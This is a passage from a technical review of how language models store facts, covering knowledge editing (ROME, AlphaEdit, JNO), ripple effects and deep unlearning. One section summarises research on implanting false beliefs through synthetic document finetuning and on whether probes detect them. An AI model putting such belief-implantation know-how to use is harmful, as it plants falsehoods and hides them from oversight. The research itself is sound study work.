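The power *A*^ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step routes between each pair of nodes. Raising the eigenvalues to a power makes the largest dominate, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues show which nodes are connected over long distances. A model that stores mainly those patterns therefore also stores approximate long-range connections. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a simplified two-layer model stored mainly these few broad patterns, even when it had enough dimensions to store every pattern. They can only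 partly explain this, and they don't know why deeper models come to learn a geometry rather than a lookup table.

Isolating a fact looks hardest when facts are stored in a shared geometry. To lower the score for Ana and Beth, training has to move one of their vectors. If it moves Ana's by δ, her score with every other entity *v* changes by δ·Φ(*v*). Those scores stay the same only if δ is at right angles to all the other vectors, which is impossible when many entities share a few dimensions. For a ring-shaped graph, the two-layer model used only two dimensions. To leave the vectors unchanged, training would have to store an exception somewhere else, which a transformer's later layers might be able to do.

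Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memory causes problems for knowledge editing and unlearning, and they cite earlier work in which edits disrupted a model's internal arrangement of entities. They did not test this and describe it as an important open problem. Their evidence comes from small and medium-sized models trained on abstract graphs, and they warn that extending it to natural language is far from straightforward. For the large star graphs, the models also had to be trained on each edge in both directions, whereas ordinary text may give a fact in only one direction, for example by repeating that Ana's mother is Beth without ever mentioning that Beth's daughter is Ana.

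### Facts as parts of a subject's vector

A shared geometry can also keep facts separate. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a subject's vector is roughly the sum of its attributes' vectors, and the feed-forward layer selects the attribute that the question is about rather than storing the facts.

They proved that this arrangement needs few dimensions. For *N* subjects and *R* relations, a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if its vectors have

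$$d = 6R \log N + 1$$

dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions instead of doubling them. The facts still take up space, because every subject needs a vector of its own, and the total number of weights is similar to that of a lookup table. The difference is that the facts about Ana are now in Ana's vector.

To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. Models with 128 dimensions memorised all the facts. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, models needed 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations per subject. In further experiments with up to 32,768 subjects, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects if the model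 could learn the subject vectors, and much faster if it couldn't.

Two further experiments tested the role of the feed-forward layer. In one, the researchers made up a new set of random facts, calculated subject vectors that would encode them, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model gave many of the new facts correctly without any retraining, so the layer had learned a general way of selecting facts.

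In the other experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the smallest change to a subject's hidden state that would swap its answer for one relation. In models with enough dimensions, that answer changed as intended and the subject's other answers mostly stayed the same. A shared geometry therefore doesn't by itself prevent a developer from changing one fact. But the facts were random, so none implied another, and the researchers calculated each change directly instead of training the model to make it. Refusal training might not find such a precise change.

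When models had too few dimensions (24 to 48 for 16 relations), 78% to 84% of their errors gave the right subject's answer to the wrong question, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. An error of this kind is like naming Ana's father when asked for her mother. In such a crowded memory, facts about the same subject interfere with each other most, so a refusal about one of them seems most likely to disturb the others.

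Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out what would be necessary for a model to answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step. One option is a feed-forward layer large enough to hold every fact as a lookup table. The other is to store the answers to the combined questions in the subject's vector, which with 16 relations means 256 two-hop answers for each subject. Neither is necessary if the model writes out the intermediate step. Under the second option, Ana's vector would store the name of her father's wife separately from the name of her mother. Suppressing the direct answer about her mother could then leave this second copy of Beth's name in place.

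### Evidence from larger models

The most direct evidence about large pretrained models comes from probes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five open models with about 0.5 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Qwen and Llama. Each probe used the subject's hidden state to predict the first token of an answer, such as a person's birthplace. The researchers tested the probes on new subjects and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people.

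They repeated the test on three of the models with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database, using only facts each model knew. The right token ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

These results fit the idea that a subject's hidden state contains its attributes as separate, readable parts, though Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for pretrained models is only correlational. The results also don't rule out a lookup table. For people, the score rose from 0.44 at the model's input to 0.69 at the best layer, and the feed-forward layers that add information to a subject's hidden state could do so by lookup. The weights would then work as an associative memory, and the hidden state would still look like the sum that Ravfogel and colleagues describe.

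The same model may therefore store facts both as separate entries and in a shared geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a transformer's geometry was less orderly than that of the simplified two-layer model, which can't form an ordinary lookup table. They conjecture that some associative memory remains in the transformer and disturbs the geometry. They also say it is unclear how to separate the two in a network with many layers. Nobody has established how much of a large language model's knowledge takes each form.

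The mix of associative and geometric storage may differ from fact to fact. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative account sufficient for unrelated facts and think the geometric one is needed only when facts depend on each other. If that holds for language models, a person's year of birth would be easier to isolate than their mother's name, which is tied to other family relationships. The mix may also depend on training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could shift it in small models by changing settings such as the learning rate, so developers might be able to train a model from the start to keep certain subjects apart.

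## What changing one fact does to the others

Knowledge editing is the most direct test of whether a developer can change one fact alone. Edits often fail to update facts that follow from the edited one, and they often alter facts that should have stayed the same.

### A rank-one edit

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. It treats the second weight matrix in a middle feed-forward layer as an associative memory and adds a single entry to it.

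Suppose the developer wants the model to name Dora as Carl's wife. ROME computes a key for Carl by placing his name after 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that reach the matrix at the last token of the name. To compute the value, it searches for a vector that makes the model complete "Carl's wife is" with "Dora" when that vector replaces the layer's output at the same token. The search also aims to preserve the model's predictions for "Carl is a", so that its general idea of Carl stays the same.

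Writing *k*\* for the key and *v*\* for the value, ROME changes the matrix *W* to:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model reads a sample of Wikipedia text. This change adds the least total squared error for the existing keys of any change that makes the layer return exactly *v*\* for *k*\*.

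Multiplying both matrices by some other key *k* and subtracting gives the effect on that key:

$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The other key receives the same change as the edited one, multiplied by the fraction. If every key has length 1 and there is no correction, *C* drops out and the fraction is the cosine similarity between the two keys. A key with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the edited one then receives half the change.

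The correction gives less weight to directions that the layer uses often. Suppose the edited key and its neighbour each consist of two equal parts at right angles, one that they share and one of their own, so that their cosine is 0.5. If *C* is ten times as large along the shared direction as along the others, the neighbour receives 1/11 of the change, or 9%, instead of the half it would receive without the correction. If *C* is only a tenth as large along the shared direction, the neighbour receives 10/11, or 91%. The correction therefore reduces the effect on keys that share common features with the edited one, but increases it when the shared features are rare, as they might be for two relatives with the same unusual surname.

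ROME's key depends only on the subject, while the relation, such as "wife", affects only the value. A question about Carl's birthplace produces nearly the same key as a question about his wife, so editing the fact about his wife changes the layer's output for "Carl" almost as much for both questions. The model can still name his birthplace only if later layers can extract it from the altered output.

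Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 factual questions, and the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to other phrasings and mostly didn't change answers about other subjects, while earlier methods did only one of the two. The tests included few questions on other facts about the edited subject or on what should follow from the edit.

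### Choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit for a given fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and edited each one at nine different layers. If edits work by replacing a stored fact, they should succeed most at the layers where tracing locates it.

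The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability, even though tracing located many of the facts in other layers.

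Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. In one version, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing results were now related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from those results.

An edit can therefore change an answer without changing the weights that, according to causal tracing, produced the old one. Refusal training may not need to find a fact to suppress it, either. But the original fact may still be in the model, which is a problem if the goal is to remove it.

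### Edits that spread too little

If Carl's wife is now Dora, then Dora's husband is Carl. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether edited models get such consequences right. It has six criteria, which the invented family can illustrate:

| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
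|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Dora's husband is now Carl |
| Compositionality I | The occupation of Carl's wife is now Dora's occupation |
| Compositionality II | The wife of Ana's father is now Dora |
| Subject aliasing | The new answer also appears when the question uses Carl's full name |
| Preservation | If the edit adds a brother for Carl, his other siblings remain |
| Relation specificity | Carl's birthplace stays the same |

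The edits came from Wikidata and included 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. They compared ROME with MEMIT, its extension to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn ordinary training updates into more local ones. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Subject aliasing was consistently high, at 86.8% or more, but most other scores were much lower. These were the averages for GPT-2 XL:

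| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The last row is the most worrying for isolating facts. The model had answered these questions about the edited subject correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed those answers. After a ROME edit, it got more than 60% of them wrong.

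ROME's update formula may explain why both failures occur together. Questions about Carl's birthplace share a key with the edited fact, so they receive most of the change although they should receive none. The prompt "Dora's husband is" should get a new answer, but it receives little of the change because its subject, and therefore its key, is different. The edit spreads according to how the keys overlap, regardless of which facts imply which. The high scores for aliases fit this explanation if two names for the same person produce similar keys.

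The models could often make the inferences they missed after editing. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion.

Consequences were especially hard to update for well-known subjects. For ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have more related facts that need to change. They also classified 200 of the failures after ROME edits to LLaMA. The model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% of these and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. In the other 45%, the edit made the model decline a question it was not meant to affect, with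 replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery".

### Predicting what an edit disturbs

Two measures of overlap may predict which other facts will change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient lists how much the probability of its answer would change if each weight changed slightly. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients for questions *q* and answers *a* about facts *x* and *y*:

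$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

The idea of overlapping keys extends to all the weights, θ. If training takes a small step of size ε along the gradient for *x*, the probability of the answer to *y* changes by about ε times the dot product of the gradients for *x* and *y*. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step would leave that probability almost unchanged.

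Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion weights. GradSim tracked how well an edit spread on the four RippleEdits criteria where an answer should change, with correlations as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation on the two criteria where answers should stay the same, so GradSim did not predict collateral damage in their tests.

In their examples, an edit's spread to other facts depended little on logic. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. An edited model might also answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language carried over poorly to the other, and the gradients for the two versions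 of a fact had almost nothing in common.

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) studied the damage that editing one fact does to facts in entirely different subject areas. CLaRE, their measure of how entangled two facts are, is the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of each subject's name, taken from the last of the middle layers that causal tracing identifies as important. It needs no gradients. They tested it on 1,000 pairs drawn from 11,427 facts. For each pair, they edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for the other, both in the scores for all possible next words and in the log-probability of the original answer.

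Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE and GradSim with the side effects of five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The rank correlation with the side effects ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim, where 1 would be a perfect match. The GradSim result seems at odds with Qin and colleagues' finding of no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, but the tests differed. Qin and colleagues distinguished rises in probability from falls, whereas Baser and colleagues measured only the size of the change and used pairs of facts from a much wider range of subjects.

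CLaRE's high correlations are good evidence that overlap matters, but they may overstate how predictable side effects generally are. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, and correlations are usually weaker among pairs that vary less. A fact's output can also shift without the answer becoming wrong. Some correlation follows from how these editors work. They change the layers that process the subject's name, so another subject with a similar hidden state in those layers should receive much of the change, as the ROME formula predicts. Training that acts elsewhere in the model may disturb a different set of facts.

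### Damage to a shared arrangement

Many facts can depend on one arrangement of entities, a case that overlap between pairs of facts doesn't capture. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues studied this case in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), using a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three different rings. In each ring, eight relations linked every entity to those one to four places away in either direction. The trained model's hidden states also formed rings, and the model could infer relations that were not stated in its training data.

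The researchers then used ROME to change individual facts. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distance between the hidden states of every pair of entities before and after the edit, and compared the two tables of distances:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

*D*∅ holds the distances before the edit, and *D*\* holds the distances after it. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so *R* is zero if no distance changed.

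The damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one in the ring. ROME was meant to preserve facts from a different ring, but accuracy on those facts fell by about 2 percentage points when the edit moved the answer one place, 67 points when it moved it two places, and about 75 points for three or four. Average distortion for the same facts rose from 1.8 for one place to 27.3 for four. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes still lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, and distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in that loss (*r*² = 0.905).

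These results support Noroozizadeh and colleagues' suspicion that a shared geometry makes editing difficult, but they show that the difficulty varies, since the smallest changes did little harm. The false facts themselves caused part of the problem. If Entity 1's neighbour changes while every other relation in the ring stays the same, the facts contradict one another, and no single ring can represent them all.

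A similar pattern appeared in a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states arrange the months of the year in a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, such as "August is eight months after January." The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Because the experiment made 36 edits to the same small group of facts, it is better evidence about accumulated damage than about changing a single fact.

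### What newer editors achieve

The two failures that ROME and the first RippleEdits scores exposed persist. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

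One of the five was AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that strengthens ROME's protection by keeping the update at right angles to a chosen set of existing keys. It doesn't guarantee protection for keys outside that set. On GPT-J, 71.2% of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same became wrong, a higher share than with ROME.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called JNO, which first lists related facts that should change and others that should not. It then jointly chooses new values for the edited fact and the related facts that should change, penalising large changes to any whose keys resemble those of facts that should not change. If the planned values don't produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit.

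They compared JNO with older editors by making 839 edits from RippleEdits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, in batches of ten. Every editor received the same lists of neighbouring facts. "Edit success" is how often the model gave the requested new answer:

| Editor | Edit success | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 43.5% |
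| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

The protocol differs from that of Cohen and colleagues, so the scores can be used to compare editors but not to measure progress since 2023. A check in JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits, which helped its scores. Without this check, JNO's relation specificity was 66.5%, still well above AlphaEdit's.

When Huang and colleagues removed JNO's penalty that protects nearby facts, relation specificity fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. Telling the editor which neighbours to protect therefore prevented some of the damage, which would fit with the damage coming partly from an incomplete specification of what should stay the same. But damage remained even with the neighbours listed, and across the five editors on GPT-J it was more common where the protected facts had keys close to one another or to the edited fact's key. Overlap could therefore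 also be a cause, though Huang and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

Newer methods also work better when a model is edited many times. After 2,000 edits to the same Llama 3 model on another benchmark, ROME's success rate was 61.5%, compared with 97.8% for AlphaEdit and 97.9% for JNO. Their scores for leaving similar subjects unchanged were 45.4%, 65.6% and 76.6%, respectively. A developer who wants to withhold thousands of facts would need a method that stays reliable over many edits and is precise on each one.

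### Teaching a false fact through documents

ROME and its successors are designed to change as little as possible. The opposite approach is to train a model on thousands of documents in which the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this synthetic document finetuning. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world where, for instance, people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

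Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from the most convincing of 20 system prompts. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far a belief had spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Models trained on documents usually answered in line with the false fact, unless it was one of the egregious ones. Prompted models did so too, but AlphaEdit's edits rarely spread this far. Part of the documents' advantage may come from the description they are based on, which includes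 possible consequences of the false fact. Training on many different kinds of document also spread the belief further than training on paraphrases of the description.

Beliefs implanted through documents also mostly persisted when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained models then gave the false answer only slightly less often, while the drop was much larger for prompted models. Most of the implanted beliefs also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, longer reasoning made almost no difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens.

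The researchers then trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. For most facts, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting produced the same result, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief will withstand challenge.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and left another 20 facts alone. They trained probes to separate the false facts from the true ones, then tested them on a fact left out of their training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five plausible claims about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false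 facts, since a probe may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents.

Training failed mainly on egregiously false facts. The model that was taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Even after training on tens of thousands of documents, a model's answers can therefore reflect a belief on one kind of question and contradict it on another.

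Early versions of the method had their own form of spillover, in which models brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. To prevent this, the researchers put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixed in ordinary web pages. These changes to the training data did not require locating the fact inside the model.

### From editing to refusal

Refusal training requires less change to a model than editing does. To change Carl's wife to Dora, a developer must override what the model learned and update everything that follows from it, whereas training the model not to name Ana's mother can leave every fact as it is. Poor propagation is therefore not in itself a failure of refusal training, but it could cause leakage if a refusal tied to Ana doesn't cover questions about Beth, just as an edit to Carl may not change the model's answers about Dora.

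The evidence of damage from editing applies only partly to refusal training. ROME-style editors change what the model retrieves as it reads the subject's name, whereas refusal training could take effect after retrieval. Refusal training also doesn't have to make the model's facts contradict one another, and such contradictions seem to have caused some of the damage in Nishi and colleagues' rings. None of these editing experiments involved training a model to refuse, so they can't show where refusal training takes effect.

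In Huang and colleagues' comparison, every editor was tested on the same model, edits and lists of neighbours, yet relation specificity ranged from 36% to 72%. Much of the damage therefore came from the editing method, which counts against treating damage as a fixed consequence of how a model stores knowledge. Even the best editor disturbed other facts about the same subject, so these results support the weaker claim that isolation is partial, at least for edits that replace one answer with another.

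## Whether a removed fact can be worked out from the facts that remain

An edit or refusal that changed only the model's answer about Ana's mother would leave in place the facts from which anyone could work out that answer. To prevent this, a developer has to remove or block some of those facts too, and how many depends on how the facts are connected.

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues call this stricter aim deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts a model knows, *U* the facts that an unlearning method removes, and *R* a set of rules such as "siblings have the same parents". Start with the remaining facts, add everything the rules imply, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the deductive closure, Ω. The method has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if the closure doesn't contain it:

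$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

Unlearning is superficial if the target fact has been removed but can still be deduced from the facts that remain. Deleting every fact would count as deep unlearning, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal removal, in which restoring any one of the deleted facts would make the target deducible again. A target can have several minimal removals, and they can differ in size.

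### The invented family in full

With only the three facts used so far, the calculation is short. Ana's mother follows from "Ana's father is Carl" and "Carl's wife is Beth", so deleting either of these along with the target is enough. But a model that knows a family usually knows more than three facts about it. Suppose Ana has a brother, Dan, with the same parents. The four people then have six ties, and each tie can appear in two forms:

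| Tie | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Beth (the target) | Ana's mother is Beth | Beth's child is Ana |
| Ana–Carl | Ana's father is Carl | Carl's child is Ana |
| Carl–Beth | Carl's wife is Beth | Beth's husband is Carl |
| Ana–Dan | Ana's brother is Dan | Dan's sister is Ana |
| Dan–Beth | Dan's mother is Beth | Beth's child is Dan |
| Dan–Carl | Dan's father is Carl | Carl's child is Dan |

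Suppose also that four rules hold, although real families often break them. First, either form of a tie implies the other, given that the names show who is male and who is female. Second, a parent's spouse is the other parent. Third, siblings have the same parents. Fourth, children who share a parent are siblings.

Deleting only "Ana's mother is Beth" achieves nothing, because "Beth's child is Ana" restores it at once. With both forms gone, four deductions still lead from Ana to Beth:

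1. Ana's father is Carl, and Carl's wife is Beth.
2. Ana's brother is Dan, and Dan's mother is Beth.
3. Ana's brother is Dan, Dan's father is Carl, and Carl's wife is Beth.
4. Ana's father is Carl, Carl's other child is Dan, and Dan's mother is Beth.

Deleting one more tie can't block all of these routes, because the route through Carl alone and the route through Dan alone have no tie in common. Deleting two more works only if the developer deletes Ana's ties to Carl and Dan, or Beth's ties to Carl and Dan. If the developer instead deletes the facts that Carl is Ana's father and Beth is Dan's mother, a questioner can still go from Ana to Dan, from Dan to Carl and from Carl to Beth.

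Each tie has two forms, so the smallest removal covers the target and five more of the family's twelve facts. It also cuts either Ana or Beth off from the rest of the family. A model that forgets nothing and only refuses would likewise have to decline every question those six facts answer, including who Ana's brother is or whom Carl married, to stop a questioner from deducing the name.

Wu and colleagues' recall score measures how much of a minimal removal a method has achieved. Suppose that, in this example, a method deletes both forms of the Ana–Beth tie and both forms of the Carl–Beth tie. It has removed four of the six facts in the closest minimal removal, so its recall is 67%, and its accuracy is 100% because it deleted nothing else. However, Dan's direct tie to Beth remains, so the deduction through Dan still works. Any recall below 100% means that at least one deduction survives.

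### Tests on an invented population

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships from one another. They taught the facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. To keep some of these facts from being deduced, more than ten facts had to be removed. For over half the facts in the dataset, a search found 6 to 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

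They compared four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the target answer less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the target answer less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights. The fourth method, named after its first use (making a model forget Harry Potter), also uses an overtrained copy, but lowers the probability of the words the copy favours.

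Gradient ascent could remove the target fact with little damage to other facts, but removing the premises it could be deduced from did much more damage. When the researchers made each method strong enough to reach a recall of at least 80%, the best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the facts it should have kept. The model therefore lost about 160 other facts to hide one, and a recall of 80% can still leave a way to deduce the hidden fact.

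These figures don't show that blocking the deductions has to remove so many other facts. The researchers gave each method only the target, not the premises behind it, so a method could block the deductions only if it happened to remove the right premises too. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent at this strength kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which suggests that it removed related facts first, whether or not they were premises.

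### Real facts and likely inferences

One real-world fact often suggests another without strictly implying it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests this with facts from YAGO, a public database built partly from Wikipedia. The researchers picked 200 facts that Llama 3 8B Instruct knew and 200 that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct knew, and applied five unlearning methods in several versions. They then asked each unlearned model about related facts, kept those it affirmed with enough confidence, and assembled them into chains of up to three facts leading from the subject of the unlearned fact to its object.

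The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini as the questioner. It rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly the remaining facts supported the target, and the unlearning score was the proportional fall in this rating. In most cases, the score was at least 20% lower than when the researchers considered only the target, and in more than half of them it was over 30% lower.

In one example, a model became unsure whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two. They don't prove it, since a firm can be known for its work with a company without having designed every building the company owns, but a questioner could still use them to make a good guess.

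The judge, o4-mini, may have learned who designed Brookfield Place in training, but the researchers read its reasoning for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Even facts that the model held with low confidence helped the judge.

The methods that forgot the targets most thoroughly often did the most damage to other answers. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to move away from the original on the targets while staying close to it elsewhere. On Llama, one version of SCRUB scored 0.959 for forgetting the targets alone, but 0.658 when related facts were counted too, and only 14.5% of the model's answers to other nearby questions stayed the same. A version of NPO that trained only a small set of added weights had lower forgetting scores, 0.690 for the targets alone and 0.585 with related facts, but left 93.6% of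 the nearby answers unchanged. Those percentages count any unchanged answer as preserved, even if it was wrong to begin with. Still, the gap between the two methods is too large for connections between facts to explain all of the damage.

### Choosing which facts to cut

A method that knows the premises can choose among them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes one that works in three steps:

1. Starting from the target's subject, it repeatedly asks the model for related facts until it finds paths to the object. It also decodes names from the model's middle layers that the model did not mention in its reply.
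2. Another language model discards paths that don't support the target.
3. The method finds the cheapest set of facts that interrupts every remaining path, where a fact costs more to remove if the model is more confident of it. It then unlearns those facts together with the target.

For Ana's family, the last step would remove either Ana's family ties or Beth's, depending on which ties the model reproduced least accurately.

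The researchers tested the method on facts about Harry Potter characters in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model, they took the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, which makes this a hard test. They scored how far unlearning disrupted the paths, from 0 to 1, and asked about 30 other facts near each target. These are the results with NPO as the underlying method:

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: disruption | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: disruption | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
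|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 0.568 | 89.7% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 64.7% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.700 | 90.0% |

Removing every supporting fact was excessive. Gemma's score on a general reasoning test also fell to zero, while its general knowledge barely changed, so the training had damaged more than the model's memory of Harry Potter. The minimum cut avoided this collapse and, on Gemma, disrupted more paths than unlearning the targets alone, without losing any more nearby answers. On Qwen, the best balance came from combining NPO with ordinary training on facts to keep, which gave a disruption score of 0.883 and left 89.1% of nearby answers unchanged.

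The disruption score is an average over paths, though, and a questioner needs only one intact path to work out a removed fact. The search also missed some paths. It found valid paths for 93% of Gemma's targets and 96% of Qwen's, whereas a search of a reference database built from the books found paths for every target. The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, average disruption fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

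### What else affects removal

Connections may affect how easily training removes a fact, quite apart from any deduction. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined this using Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a network for each subject by linking names that occur together in the source texts. What they call entanglement is a score for a prompt, not a measure of overlap between hidden states. It adds up the names in the prompt, giving less weight to those further from the network's central figures:

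$$\text{score} = \sum_n f_n \times 0.85^{h_n}$$

Here *f* is how often a name appears in the prompt and *h* is its distance from the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry Potter and a minor character two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

The researchers tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models answered prompts with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. A version of the Harry Potter method that trains the model to give generic continuations weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Well-connected facts thus seemed to survive the Harry Potter method better than isolated facts did, but they seemed to survive gradient ascent less well. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share more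 weights with the other facts to be forgotten, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

The reversal is uncertain. The negative correlations account for only 2% to 6% of the variation. To test for causation, the researchers reworded prompts to raise or lower their scores, and the models' recall changed as the correlations predicted. But before the rewording, the models trained with gradient ascent had answered 37% of the high-scoring prompts correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, which is the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. Raising a prompt's score also means naming more related people or events, which may help or confuse the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how wording affects recall than of how the model stores the fact.

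There is firmer evidence that the form of the training text affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same invented facts in different ways, then tried to remove some of them. They measured how well the models retained the other facts as they lost the targeted ones. Teaching each fact in several paraphrases instead of one sentence gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small.

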